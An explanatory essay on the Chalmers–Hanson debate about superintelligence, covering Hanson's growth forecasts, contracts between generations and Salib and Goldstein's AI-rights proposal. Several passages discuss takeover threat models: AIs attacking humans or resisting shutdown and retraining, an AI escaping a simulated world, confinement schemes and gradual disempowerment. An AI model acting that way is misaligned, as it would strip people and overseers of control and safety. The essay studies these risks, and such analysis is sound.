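# Robin Hanson on conflict between humans and superintelligent machines, from his 2012 reply to David Chalmers to The Age of Em

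## Chalmers's case that superintelligence raises a special danger

The philosopher David Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about what sort of conflict to expect with superintelligent machines, which would be far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers thinks the danger is special because so much would depend on what the machines value. Hanson thinks these are the same conflicts that older and younger generations have always had, and that law and contract can manage them.

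Chalmers became known for his work on consciousness, especially for separating the "easy" problems of explaining what a mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining why doing it comes with any experience. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but he relies mostly on the study of economic growth to address questions about machine intelligence.

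In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers took an idea that had circulated mainly in internet forums, popular books and workshops and laid it out as premises and a conclusion. He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false, though he did not think his argument was conclusive.

### From AI to AI++

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Chalmers calls this process an intelligence explosion, or a singularity. He distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which fast computers design faster ones, because either could happen without the other.

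He distinguishes three levels. AI, in his usage, is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is machine intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
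3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and both are deliberately loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. The loose time scale makes the argument easier to defend. It also leaves open how sudden the change would be, and much of the later dispute depends on that.

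A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a general reluctance to go ahead, or an enforced ban. The definition has to be roughly this narrow, because if "defeater" covered anything that might prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but he does not count on them. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, since holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

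Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of law-governed parts, that people will become able to emulate it, and that an emulation would count as AI. He measures intelligence by behavior alone here, so the argument does not depend on whether the emulation is conscious. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Two years later, in a reply to critics also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. One reason was an objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined. Intelligence might evolve on hardly any planets, and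 the beings who wondered about it would still find themselves on one of those few.

The second premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce something more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible. Sexual reproduction, so far the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, does not, and neither does brain emulation, because past a certain point copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers still expects emulations to speed the way to AI+, because they could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and because researchers could modify them and learn from them.

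The third premise draws on Good's reasoning and is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its maker by some margin. Chalmers needs each system in the series to be able to make a successor that exceeds it by at least that margin, since enough steps of a fixed size will add up to AI++. He bases this on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation managed a 10 percent gain, a hundredfold increase would take 49 generations. But if a gain of 10 percent led to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the series would level off about 21 percent above its starting point, without an intelligence explosion.

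Chalmers offers fairly little evidence against this kind of fading. He observes that small differences in design ability among people, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to go with enormous differences in what they design. That comparison is within one species, and it is hard to know how far above human ability the pattern continues. In 2012 Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. His fallback is that a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond people, even without better algorithms.

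### Two worries about values

Chalmers leaves open whether all this would be good or bad on the whole. An intelligence explosion might end disease and poverty. He allows that there is a case, from a neutral standpoint, for replacing humans with more intelligent and complex beings, though this would plausibly be bad from a human standpoint. He worries about what would happen to people and the things they care about.

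One worry is that the machines may not defer to us. People and machines could compete for space, energy and much else, and some ways of making intelligent machines seem likely to select against deference. If developers produce AI by artificial evolution, the systems that survive are those best at reproducing themselves, and Chalmers thinks such systems are not especially likely to defer to another species. Programmers who write a system's goals by hand have some direct control over its values, but developers of systems that learn or evolve can influence values only indirectly, by rewarding or selecting certain kinds of action.

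Chalmers's other worry is that an AI++ could endanger humans without being their rival. In a world with AI++, what happens may depend largely on what the AI++ values. For example, he thinks we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run alongside a system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. Even if the system valued human lives, but only as instances of conscious or intelligent life, the chances of human survival would be "at best unclear".

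The danger is greater because a single lapse anywhere in the series could be enough. Even if the designers got the first AI+ right and every later system tried to pass on its values, an emergency could force one of these systems to build a powerful successor without time to get the values just right.

Chalmers is not certain, but he leans towards David Hume's view that a being could be fully rational and still want anything at all. On that view, nobody can rely on a superintelligence to be benign just because it is intelligent. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion too.

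So Chalmers looks for ways to get the values right in advance. He would rather begin with emulated or enhanced human brains, which would start out with human values and with failings that people at least understand. But he thinks other kinds of machine may well reach AI+ first. His ideal for those, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is AI whose makers can prove that it and every system descended from it will always hold certain benign values. Chalmers thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI or AI++ to be developed in such a constrained way. Without a proof, he would have developers make as sure as they can that the first generation of AI+ shares our values, then let those systems work out how best to perpetuate them.

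He also recommends going slowly. Developers could give early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, which would leave time to study each generation before the next, and they could keep those systems inside simulated worlds. He doesn't expect simulated worlds to be a permanent solution, because an AI++ that wanted to get out of one almost certainly would.

In footnote 19 of his paper, Chalmers cites a 2009 piece in which Hanson argued that it matters more for AI systems to be law-abiding than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Chalmers assumes a lot in this comparison, since ants own no property and sign no contracts. He and Hanson disagree partly about whether people would be that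 marginal in a world of AI+.

If AI+ or AI++ arrives, Chalmers sees four options for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. In isolation, people and machines would have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lived in a virtual world. He thinks many people would dislike being cut off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would share a world with machines superior to them. This might not work, because the machines would run so much faster, and he thinks it would threaten the significance of human lives. He would much prefer to be the machines' peer, even if they valued human happiness above everything.

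That leaves integration, the option Chalmers likes best, in which people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or by "uploading" (moving a mind from a brain to a computer) and then enhancing the upload. In the long run it would probably mean giving up the biological brain. This is risky because people would survive the move only if the upload were still the same person, and Chalmers regards whether it would be as a difficult question.

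### The symposium, and the earlier debate over foom

In his *Introduction*, the guest editor Uziel Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers came up with the idea of a symposium at a party after the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, where Chalmers had spoken about the singularity. The 26 responses filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. They came from nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and various others, including Hanson, the only economist.

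Chalmers sorted the articles by attitude. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so leaned that way or at least treated the possibility with sympathy, and about seven rejected the claim outright. He called three "mildly skeptical", those by Daniel Dennett, Jesse Prinz and Hanson, because they played the singularity down without quite saying that it would not happen. The label could mislead in Hanson's case, because Awret reports that he accepts all three of Chalmers's premises and bases his expectations more on long-run economic trends than on Good's argument about machines designing machines. Hanson doubts that any of this is as special as Chalmers makes it sound.

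Hanson was also one of only three commentators who wrote mainly about how to handle the transition, along with the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch for attempts to build other AI+ and block them until people understood the risks better. Yampolskiy analyzed how to confine an AI so that it cannot escape. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) relied instead on contracts between generations. Chalmers answered that machines so much more powerful than people might see little reason to honor such contracts.

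Some of this disagreement goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks in a series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in machine capability. By fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by local he meant that one system would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. The jump would come from an AI that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms and then uses the better algorithms for the next redesign, which people cannot do with their neurons. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent. Hanson mainly doubted that the jump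 would be local. He could imagine AI as a whole sector growing very quickly, but if many developers shared standards, and if their systems improved mostly by accumulating knowledge that others could use too, he found it hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that this overlooked the possibility that AIs could outrun humans as a group even if they never outran one another.

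In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson later accused Chalmers of falling back on foom-like scenarios when pressed. Chalmers's 2010 argument does not strictly require such a scenario. Its time scales allow the move from AI to AI++ to take decades, and Chalmers remarks that an AI+ that was not the first of its kind might be subject to controls from the others. But he makes that remark while discussing what could block the path to AI++, and he does not return to it when he warns of disaster from a powerful system with the wrong values. That warning is most convincing when no other system is strong enough to stop the dangerous one.

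## Hanson's case that these are ordinary conflicts between generations

Hanson instead assumes that many parties have some power and each has to get along with the rest. He had worked on this view for eighteen years before his reply to Chalmers appeared. Over that time he compared machines to short people, to foreigners and finally to a younger generation.

### Short people, retirees and foreigners

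Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that people would learn to upload human brains before they learned to design a human-level machine intelligence from scratch. He expected uploads to copy themselves quickly and drive wages down, even as total wealth rose. Ordinary people could still come out ahead if they owned enough capital, including shares in the firms that lent uploads the money for their new brains and bodies. But they would then depend on the uploads to repay those loans, and the uploads might refuse and seize everything else as well.

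Hanson answered by asking what would happen if our children refused to pay back their student loans, or if short people rose up tonight and killed all the tall people. He wrote that plenty of groups could take over by force if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people who killed tall people would have to worry that blond people might be next, and they also have tall friends. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations. So he advised letting uploads live and work among other people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought banishing them to space or owning them as property might be especially unwise. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

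In October 2009, in the blog post that Chalmers later cited, Hanson asked what sort of neighbors people should want. He had asked his law and economics students a version of this question, and most of them wanted robots that were weak, stupid and easily killed. At a workshop that month, about two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would look for a place where their skills were worth something, goods were cheap, and nobody was likely to rob or kill them. They would not look for a nation of sickly fools or choose one by its answers to a survey of values.

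Hanson thought that once robots were vastly more capable than people, human skills would not be worth much, and the choice would be more like choosing a country to retire in. A retiree mostly needs the locals to respect property. If the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, he expected human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

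His commenters kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate everyone, so the next day he wrote *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009). He pointed out that the rest of society could, in principle, agree to kill its retirees and save the cost of keeping them. But this would be hard to organize, so the victims would have to be a large group for the savings to justify the effort. Having done it once, people could do it again more easily, and everyone still alive would have more reason to fear the next round. A well-integrated group would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest another group instead. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate everyone over 100, as long as the robots stayed integrated and became powerful gradually, respecting the law at each step.

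The argument depends on robots being afraid of one another. If robots saw humans as clearly separate, they could watch humans die without fearing for themselves. One commenter objected that genocide has not been rare in the past two centuries. Hanson's 1994 essay allows for considerable violence between segregated groups, so his case depends heavily on whether people and machines would be as intermingled as he hopes.

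Hanson responded directly to Chalmers in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), which criticized Chalmers's paper for an "unhealthy obsession with foreigner values". He argued that people have three standard reasons to fear foreigners, and that Chalmers had given no others for fearing robots. One is an old fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. Trade, contracts, law and treaties now work between people who look and act very differently. Each side needs to know what behavior to expect and to speak a language the other can translate, but their values can otherwise differ.

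People may also fear that richer outsiders will outbid them for things like houses with a sea view. Different values would reduce this competition, because outsiders who prefer mountains would not bid for sea views. Worse, humans could end up like horses after cars arrived, when most horses could not earn enough to live on. Hanson thought modest savings, high interest rates and secure property rights would protect people's descendants from that. Horses had no savings, but this difference protects humans only if their property rights hold.

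Hanson took the remaining risks, war and theft, seriously. He argued that people should get better at making commitments and monitoring key acts, because large-scale peace depends much more on these than on empathy with distant people. Meanwhile, he would treat robots like any other foreigners, cautiously but expecting both sides to gain from trade.

When commenters missed the point, Hanson added a note saying that robots could be dangerous and that their values made some difference. But he thought it mattered more that people and machines live mixed together, so that natural alliances include both, and that each group use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace internally and with the other group. A machine that cheated a human would then damage a system it needed for dealing with other machines.

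### Superintelligence from growth alone

Hanson repeated these two priorities in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post announcing his comment for the journal. He described the comment as mainly a complaint that people should already have known most of what Chalmers said, including that they should expect superintelligence. Hanson calls a machine, person, city or nation intelligent if it does well across a wide range of mental tasks. By that standard, civilization has already become far more intelligent, and its capacities have grown faster and faster.

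Hanson divides the past into growth eras. The forager population doubled about every 100,000 years, the farming population about every 1,000 years, and over the last century the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. So farmers grew about 100 times faster than foragers, and industry has grown about 67 times faster than farming. If the next era brought a similar jump, the doubling time would shrink to between 1.8 and 2.7 months, and the economy would grow roughly 20-fold to 100-fold in a year. Hanson himself summarizes the new doubling time as "every few months or less".

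Hanson estimates when the next era will begin by counting doublings. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he counted nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next is about due, and in 2012 he wrote that it should start within a century or so.

The statistical work behind this is older still. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a combination of three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The three versions of the forecast differ a good deal:

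| Source | Foraging doubled every | Farming doubled every | Industry doubles every | Next era would double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | 250,000 years | 900 years | 15 years | a week to a month |
| Hanson, 2012 | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 15 years | a few months or less |

The 1998 figure for industry is so low because, in that model, the shift from farming is still under way and growth has yet to reach its full speed. The 2008 forecast doesn't quite follow from the article's own numbers. The past speed-ups it gives, 60-fold and 250-fold, would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Another fit in the 1998 paper, which uses four curves, allows the next doubling time to be as long as four years.

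### Chalmers's objection about timing

Chalmers was surprised that Hanson considered his conclusion too weak to be significant. He thought Hanson had ignored how soon superintelligence was supposed to arrive. Hanson had mentioned the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade. Over 300 years that makes 90 points, which would take people to AI+ but nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice. Economic and cultural growth might do more, but by Hanson's own account an increase on that scale had taken 100,000 years. Growth would have to speed up enormously to produce another within centuries, and Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument that it would.

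This is too hasty, because most of the speed-up has already happened. On Hanson's 2012 figures, the last 100,000 years included perhaps 15 economic doublings: about one in the forager era, five in the farming era, a few in the early industrial era and seven in the past century. At the present rate, another 15 would take 225 years, which is "within centuries" even without a new growth era. In a new era, they would take about two to three and a half years.

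But these are doublings of population and output, and output could double because there were twice as many people with the same minds. Hanson anticipates this objection and argues that it is civilization's total capacity that cures diseases and ends poverty. This is a reasonable reply about the benefits, but it does less to answer Chalmers's worry about how a particular system far more intelligent than any human would act on its values, since a very rich world might contain no such system.

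For individual minds, Hanson suggests that centuries of Flynn-like gains could be enough if growth sped up again. This assumes that IQ gains would speed up along with the economy, and the recent record is discouraging. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025), a study of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, cites earlier research that found weaker gains since the 1980s and stagnating or falling scores in several countries, including Denmark, Finland and the United States. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (2024) reports that figural reasoning scores fell by about five IQ points in a decade, based on tests of 19,474 secondary school students. Meanwhile, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman (2020), writing for Open Philanthropy.

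Hanson's case for a new era extrapolates from two transitions, and the evidence for the earlier one is poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found most premodern growth data extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer's widely used estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book, and Hanson's 1998 series relies on the same population estimates. Garfinkel was testing a rival theory, that growth accelerated smoothly as the economy got bigger, and he found little support for that either. One commenter defended smooth acceleration and objected that three exponential curves have more adjustable parameters but still fit the data after 1500 terribly.

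Hanson acknowledged some of this in 1998. He reran his models on data up to 1900 to see how well they would have predicted the next century. The four-curve model forecast 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred three-curve model forecast only 22-fold. He concluded that the models were worse at predicting timing than growth rates. When he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, his preferred model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996.

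In 2012 Hanson wrote that his forecast of a speed-up needed "no further assumptions" beyond the continuation of past trends. But he had argued in IEEE Spectrum that the whole economy could grow that much faster only if something relieved the shortage of human time and attention, and his candidate was machine intelligence. So the growth record doesn't really support a forecast of superintelligence without Chalmers's first premise, that there will be AI. He may not need the more doubtful premise that each generation of machines can design a better one, because he thought machines merely as capable as people at most mental tasks would be enough to start the new era.

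People who now expect a speed-up also tend to argue from machine labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes industrial growth accelerating once human labor is no longer the bottleneck, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios for the economic effect that range from an extra 0.12 percentage points of growth a year to growth of 30 percent or more, with "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". In Hanson's next era, the economy would double between four and seven times a year.

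### What generations fight about

Hanson argues that superintelligence is the default. He counts as our descendants anything, biological or machine, that originates from us and whose form and details echo ours. Unless everyone in the future is equally superintelligent, newer, more capable generations will live alongside older, less capable ones.

Generations that overlap compete for resources. Children are at the mercy of adults, and the old are also vulnerable, both because their capacities fade and because later generations tend to have greater capacities. Hanson says that in the extreme a new generation might exterminate an old one. Natural selection made people care enough about infants and elderly relatives to keep the species going, though people have still killed both in severe shortages. Modern economies also protect the old, because people save in midlife and strangers usually honor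 those savings later, though crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation can reduce them.

Generations also disagree about values. The old want the young to remember them and to stay loyal to a clan, a religion, a nation or a moral code, but they often don't get their way. Hanson thinks most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the ways our loyalties have changed. The old can try to indoctrinate the young, but the effects may fade quickly after the old die.

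He then classes Chalmers's worry that machines might compete with us and not defer to us as the old generation's worry about resources, and his worry that they might hold the wrong values as its worry about loyalty. He also reads Chalmers's preference for becoming superintelligent ourselves as a wish that one's own generation should always have the highest capacity, so that it never has to live in a retirement community or among more capable juniors.

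Generational conflict is a good description of conflict between humans and superintelligent machines, but it leaves open how bad the conflict could get, because a change of religion among one's grandchildren and the end of the human species both count as a younger generation departing from an older one's values. Hanson claims that Chalmers gave no reason to think the machine version is interestingly different in kind, and he invites anyone who disagrees to say what the difference is.

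### Contracts instead of proofs

Hanson's remedy is strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. Retirement contracts let an older generation save for its later years. Bequest contracts let it pay younger generations to keep certain loyalties after it is gone, for example by leaving money on condition that the heirs keep up a custom. The old could afford to pay well, because a sum invested at 5 percent a year grows more than 130-fold in a century.

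Hanson argues that far more capable descendants would have reason to keep paying because they would need contracts themselves, and he doesn't rely on their gratitude. He expects them to use contracts for their own purposes and to build large social orders on the assumption that courts will enforce them. If they cancelled the contracts of the old, people might wonder which contracts would be cancelled next, and the practice could break down. This is the argument about short people applied to contracts instead of lives. The argument works best if enforcement is simple, consistent and broad, so that nobody can easily treat the contracts of the old as a special category. Chalmers doubts that far more powerful machines would honor them, and Hanson concedes that his approach is "not guaranteed to work in all possible scenarios".

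Hanson compares contracts with Chalmers's ideal of AI systems with provably benign values. He argues that even attempting such a proof would require strict control over everything that might ever produce a descendant with values people disliked. He thinks contracts are far easier and safer, and have many successful historical precedents.

The precedents are much better for retirement than for bequests. Hanson notes that courts now enforce few bequest terms that try to control later generations, out of a distaste for "dead hands". The part of his plan that deals with values would therefore need courts to start enforcing such terms and to continue until the practice became entrenched. Otherwise, the old might keep their pensions but have little say over what their descendants valued.

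Hanson also lists ways in which future conflicts might differ from past ones. Copying minds directly, instead of raising new ones from infancy, might keep the values of new generations closer to those of the old. Encoding values explicitly might make indoctrination easier and more reliable. Both would help the older generation. But with longer lives or faster growth, more generations could be alive at once, with larger gaps in capacity between them.

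Hanson predicts faster growth. By his figures, a farmer would have seen the world economy grow by about 3 percent over 40 years of adult life, while someone living now can expect it to grow about sixfold over the same span. In the next era, sixfold growth would take five to seven months.

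## Where they part: power, speed and values

Chalmers answered the contract proposal in one paragraph of his 2012 reply. He thought the comparison with generations failed because the young are only somewhat more powerful than the old, whereas AI+ systems could be enormously more powerful than people. In his view, humans might be unable to pay the machines enough to match what they could gain by doing something else, and the machines might have little incentive to respect human law.

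Chalmers thought both problems depended on what the machines valued. If their values were enough like ours, the machines might want something people had and see a point in legal stability. Even then he was doubtful, given the history of indigenous and invading societies. So anyone who followed Hanson's approach would still have to keep the machines' values within an acceptable range.

Hanson can partly answer the historical example, because he had always expected more violence between segregated groups, and invaders and indigenous peoples mostly lived apart under separate laws. But many also traded with each other and signed treaties, which settler governments often broke once they no longer needed the other side.

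### What keeps a stronger party to its contracts

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have since worked out a version of the contract idea in much more detail than Hanson did. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose that the law let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. They have in mind systems that can plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from ours, and are strong enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to win a war without losses.

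Salib and Goldstein begin with a game between humans and AIs. If the players leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If one attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both attack, though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein think present law puts people and AIs in roughly this position, because an AI is its owner's property and the owner will want to shut down or retrain one that has the wrong goals. This gives the AI reason to resist and people reason to act first.

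A peace treaty wouldn't help, since nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. Salib told Daniel Filan in *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" Salib and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary trade, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer cure. In their model, each round of trade earns each side 3 points, and an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by a surprise attack.

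This result holds only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would in general just mean more rounds. But discounting can also remove the result altogether. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one round a day, that allows a discount of at most about 20 percent a year. In Hanson's next growth era, with the economy doubling every two or three months, interest rates might be around 1 percent a day. The gains from each trade would presumably grow as well, and the point values are only illustrative, but faster growth would not obviously make peace more attractive.

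The AIs also have to keep wanting something from people. They could buy up our land and energy, but after that human labor would have to be worth something to them. Salib and Goldstein think it might be, even if AIs became better than people at every job. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, it would do better to seize the power supply and let them die.

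Hanson's retirees are in a weaker position than the accountant, because they live on savings and have no work to sell. In Salib and Goldstein's model, nothing would stop the AIs from taking those savings. But the model treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out each machine's fear that the others might do the same to it, which is what Hanson relies on most. Salib and Goldstein's argument supports Hanson well as long as people have useful work, but after that his case depends on the machines worrying about precedent.

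The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein mention, suggests that such worries are not always enough. It went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not get their money back, and they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. So Hanson is right that robbing one group can damage trade for everyone. But the Inquisition carried on anyway, using the money to find more victims, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

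Salib and Goldstein have a better answer than Hanson gave to Chalmers's question about why machines would respect our law. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law, so a threat of punishment won't deter it. If it owns property and has contracts it wants to keep, a court can fine it. They also argue that people would not treat AIs this way unless the law changed, since few judges would enforce a contract for an AI that was legally somebody's property.

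But they concede Chalmers's point about extreme differences in power. If an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade, giving it rights would make no difference, and they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point, and they would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely to keep them from reaching it. AI++, as Chalmers defines it, could well be that powerful. If it is, contracts might keep the peace for a while as AIs approach superintelligence and then stop working.

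### Losing influence without a breach of contract

Chalmers and Hanson both discuss whether the machines would break their agreements, but people could lose most of their influence even if the machines kept every one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. For over a century, about 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. If AI did the work, money would mostly stop flowing to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

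This can happen without any machine rebelling. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and the winners could use their money to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a harsher one in which AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

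The milder outcome is close to what Hanson recommends, a comfortable retirement in which humans are no longer central. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, so this part of the disagreement is about what people should want. The harsher outcome is a problem for Hanson on his own terms, because a pension's value depends on what it can buy. He expects high returns on savings to cover this, which would help people who own enough capital to begin with. But he also says that taxes and inflation reduce savings, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could use either without breaking any contracts.

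*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. People losing their incomes would presumably try to interrupt it, and they would still have votes for a good while. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic pressures would also work on politics and culture, making resistance harder. That tendency seems plausible to me, but they do not show that it would be strong enough to overcome resistance.

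### Whether speed creates the gap

Hanson replied that Chalmers had assumed the difference in power without explaining where it would come from. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson agreed that contracts would be inadequate if one machine came out of a basement and took over the world. But Chalmers had said only that a great deal of growth would happen within centuries. Even if the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, with shorter gaps between generations, Hanson saw no reason why our descendants could not manage their conflicts as our ancestors did, with events closer together in time.

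Our ancestors also differed enormously in power from their distant descendants, who had little reason to care what their ancestors wanted. Hanson argues that conflict stayed manageable mainly because overlapping generations had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values.

Hanson uses a thought experiment to answer a possible objection, that faster growth would make many more generations overlap. In it, the industrial revolution never happened and the economy still doubles only once in a thousand years, but people have learned to preserve brains in plastic and revive them. Each generation preserves a few of its members for revival over the next thousand generations. He asks whether it would then become crucial for the present generation to ensure that no future one ever had the wrong values.

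It probably wouldn't, if the question is whether society would hold together, but the people preserved in plastic might see it differently. They have no power and depend on every generation before their revival to keep them safe. If each generation independently had a 99.9 percent chance of doing so, someone due for revival after a thousand generations would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving that long. Well-established institutions might do better, but Chalmers saw much the same weakness in a long series of machines, where one failure could be enough.

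Biological humans would be in a similar position, because they would not speed up with everything else. Hanson himself says relative speeds are what matter. He wouldn't mind a cancer growing ten times faster if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster. By that standard, human lives would be slow. At the pace he forecasts for the next era, someone with 40 years left to live would see more than 150 doublings of the economy, if the pace lasted that long. People would have roughly as much power as the first generation or two of machines, but they would also have to live alongside all the later generations.

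So even without foom, machines could become far more powerful than people. Chalmers needs to assume foom only to support his fear of a single system that nothing else could stop.

Hanson had been arguing against that possibility for years. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined someone who discovered a grand theory of betterness, used it to improve both himself and the theory, and soon ruled the world. This sounds silly because there is probably no such theory to find. Hanson suspected that intelligence was similar, a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), his response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he again doubted that one small project could improve itself faster than the rest of the world combined. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he explained that economic growth is steady because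 innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy".

Hanson's views have a mixed record on modern AI. The same general training methods have improved programming, mathematics and many other skills together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each skill needs its own improvements. But rivals have adopted the methods quickly, as he expected. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures leave out the stronger models that leading labs keep to themselves, so the real leads are probably longer.

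A three-month lead is short today, but it could matter far more in Hanson's next era, when the economy would double at least once in that time.

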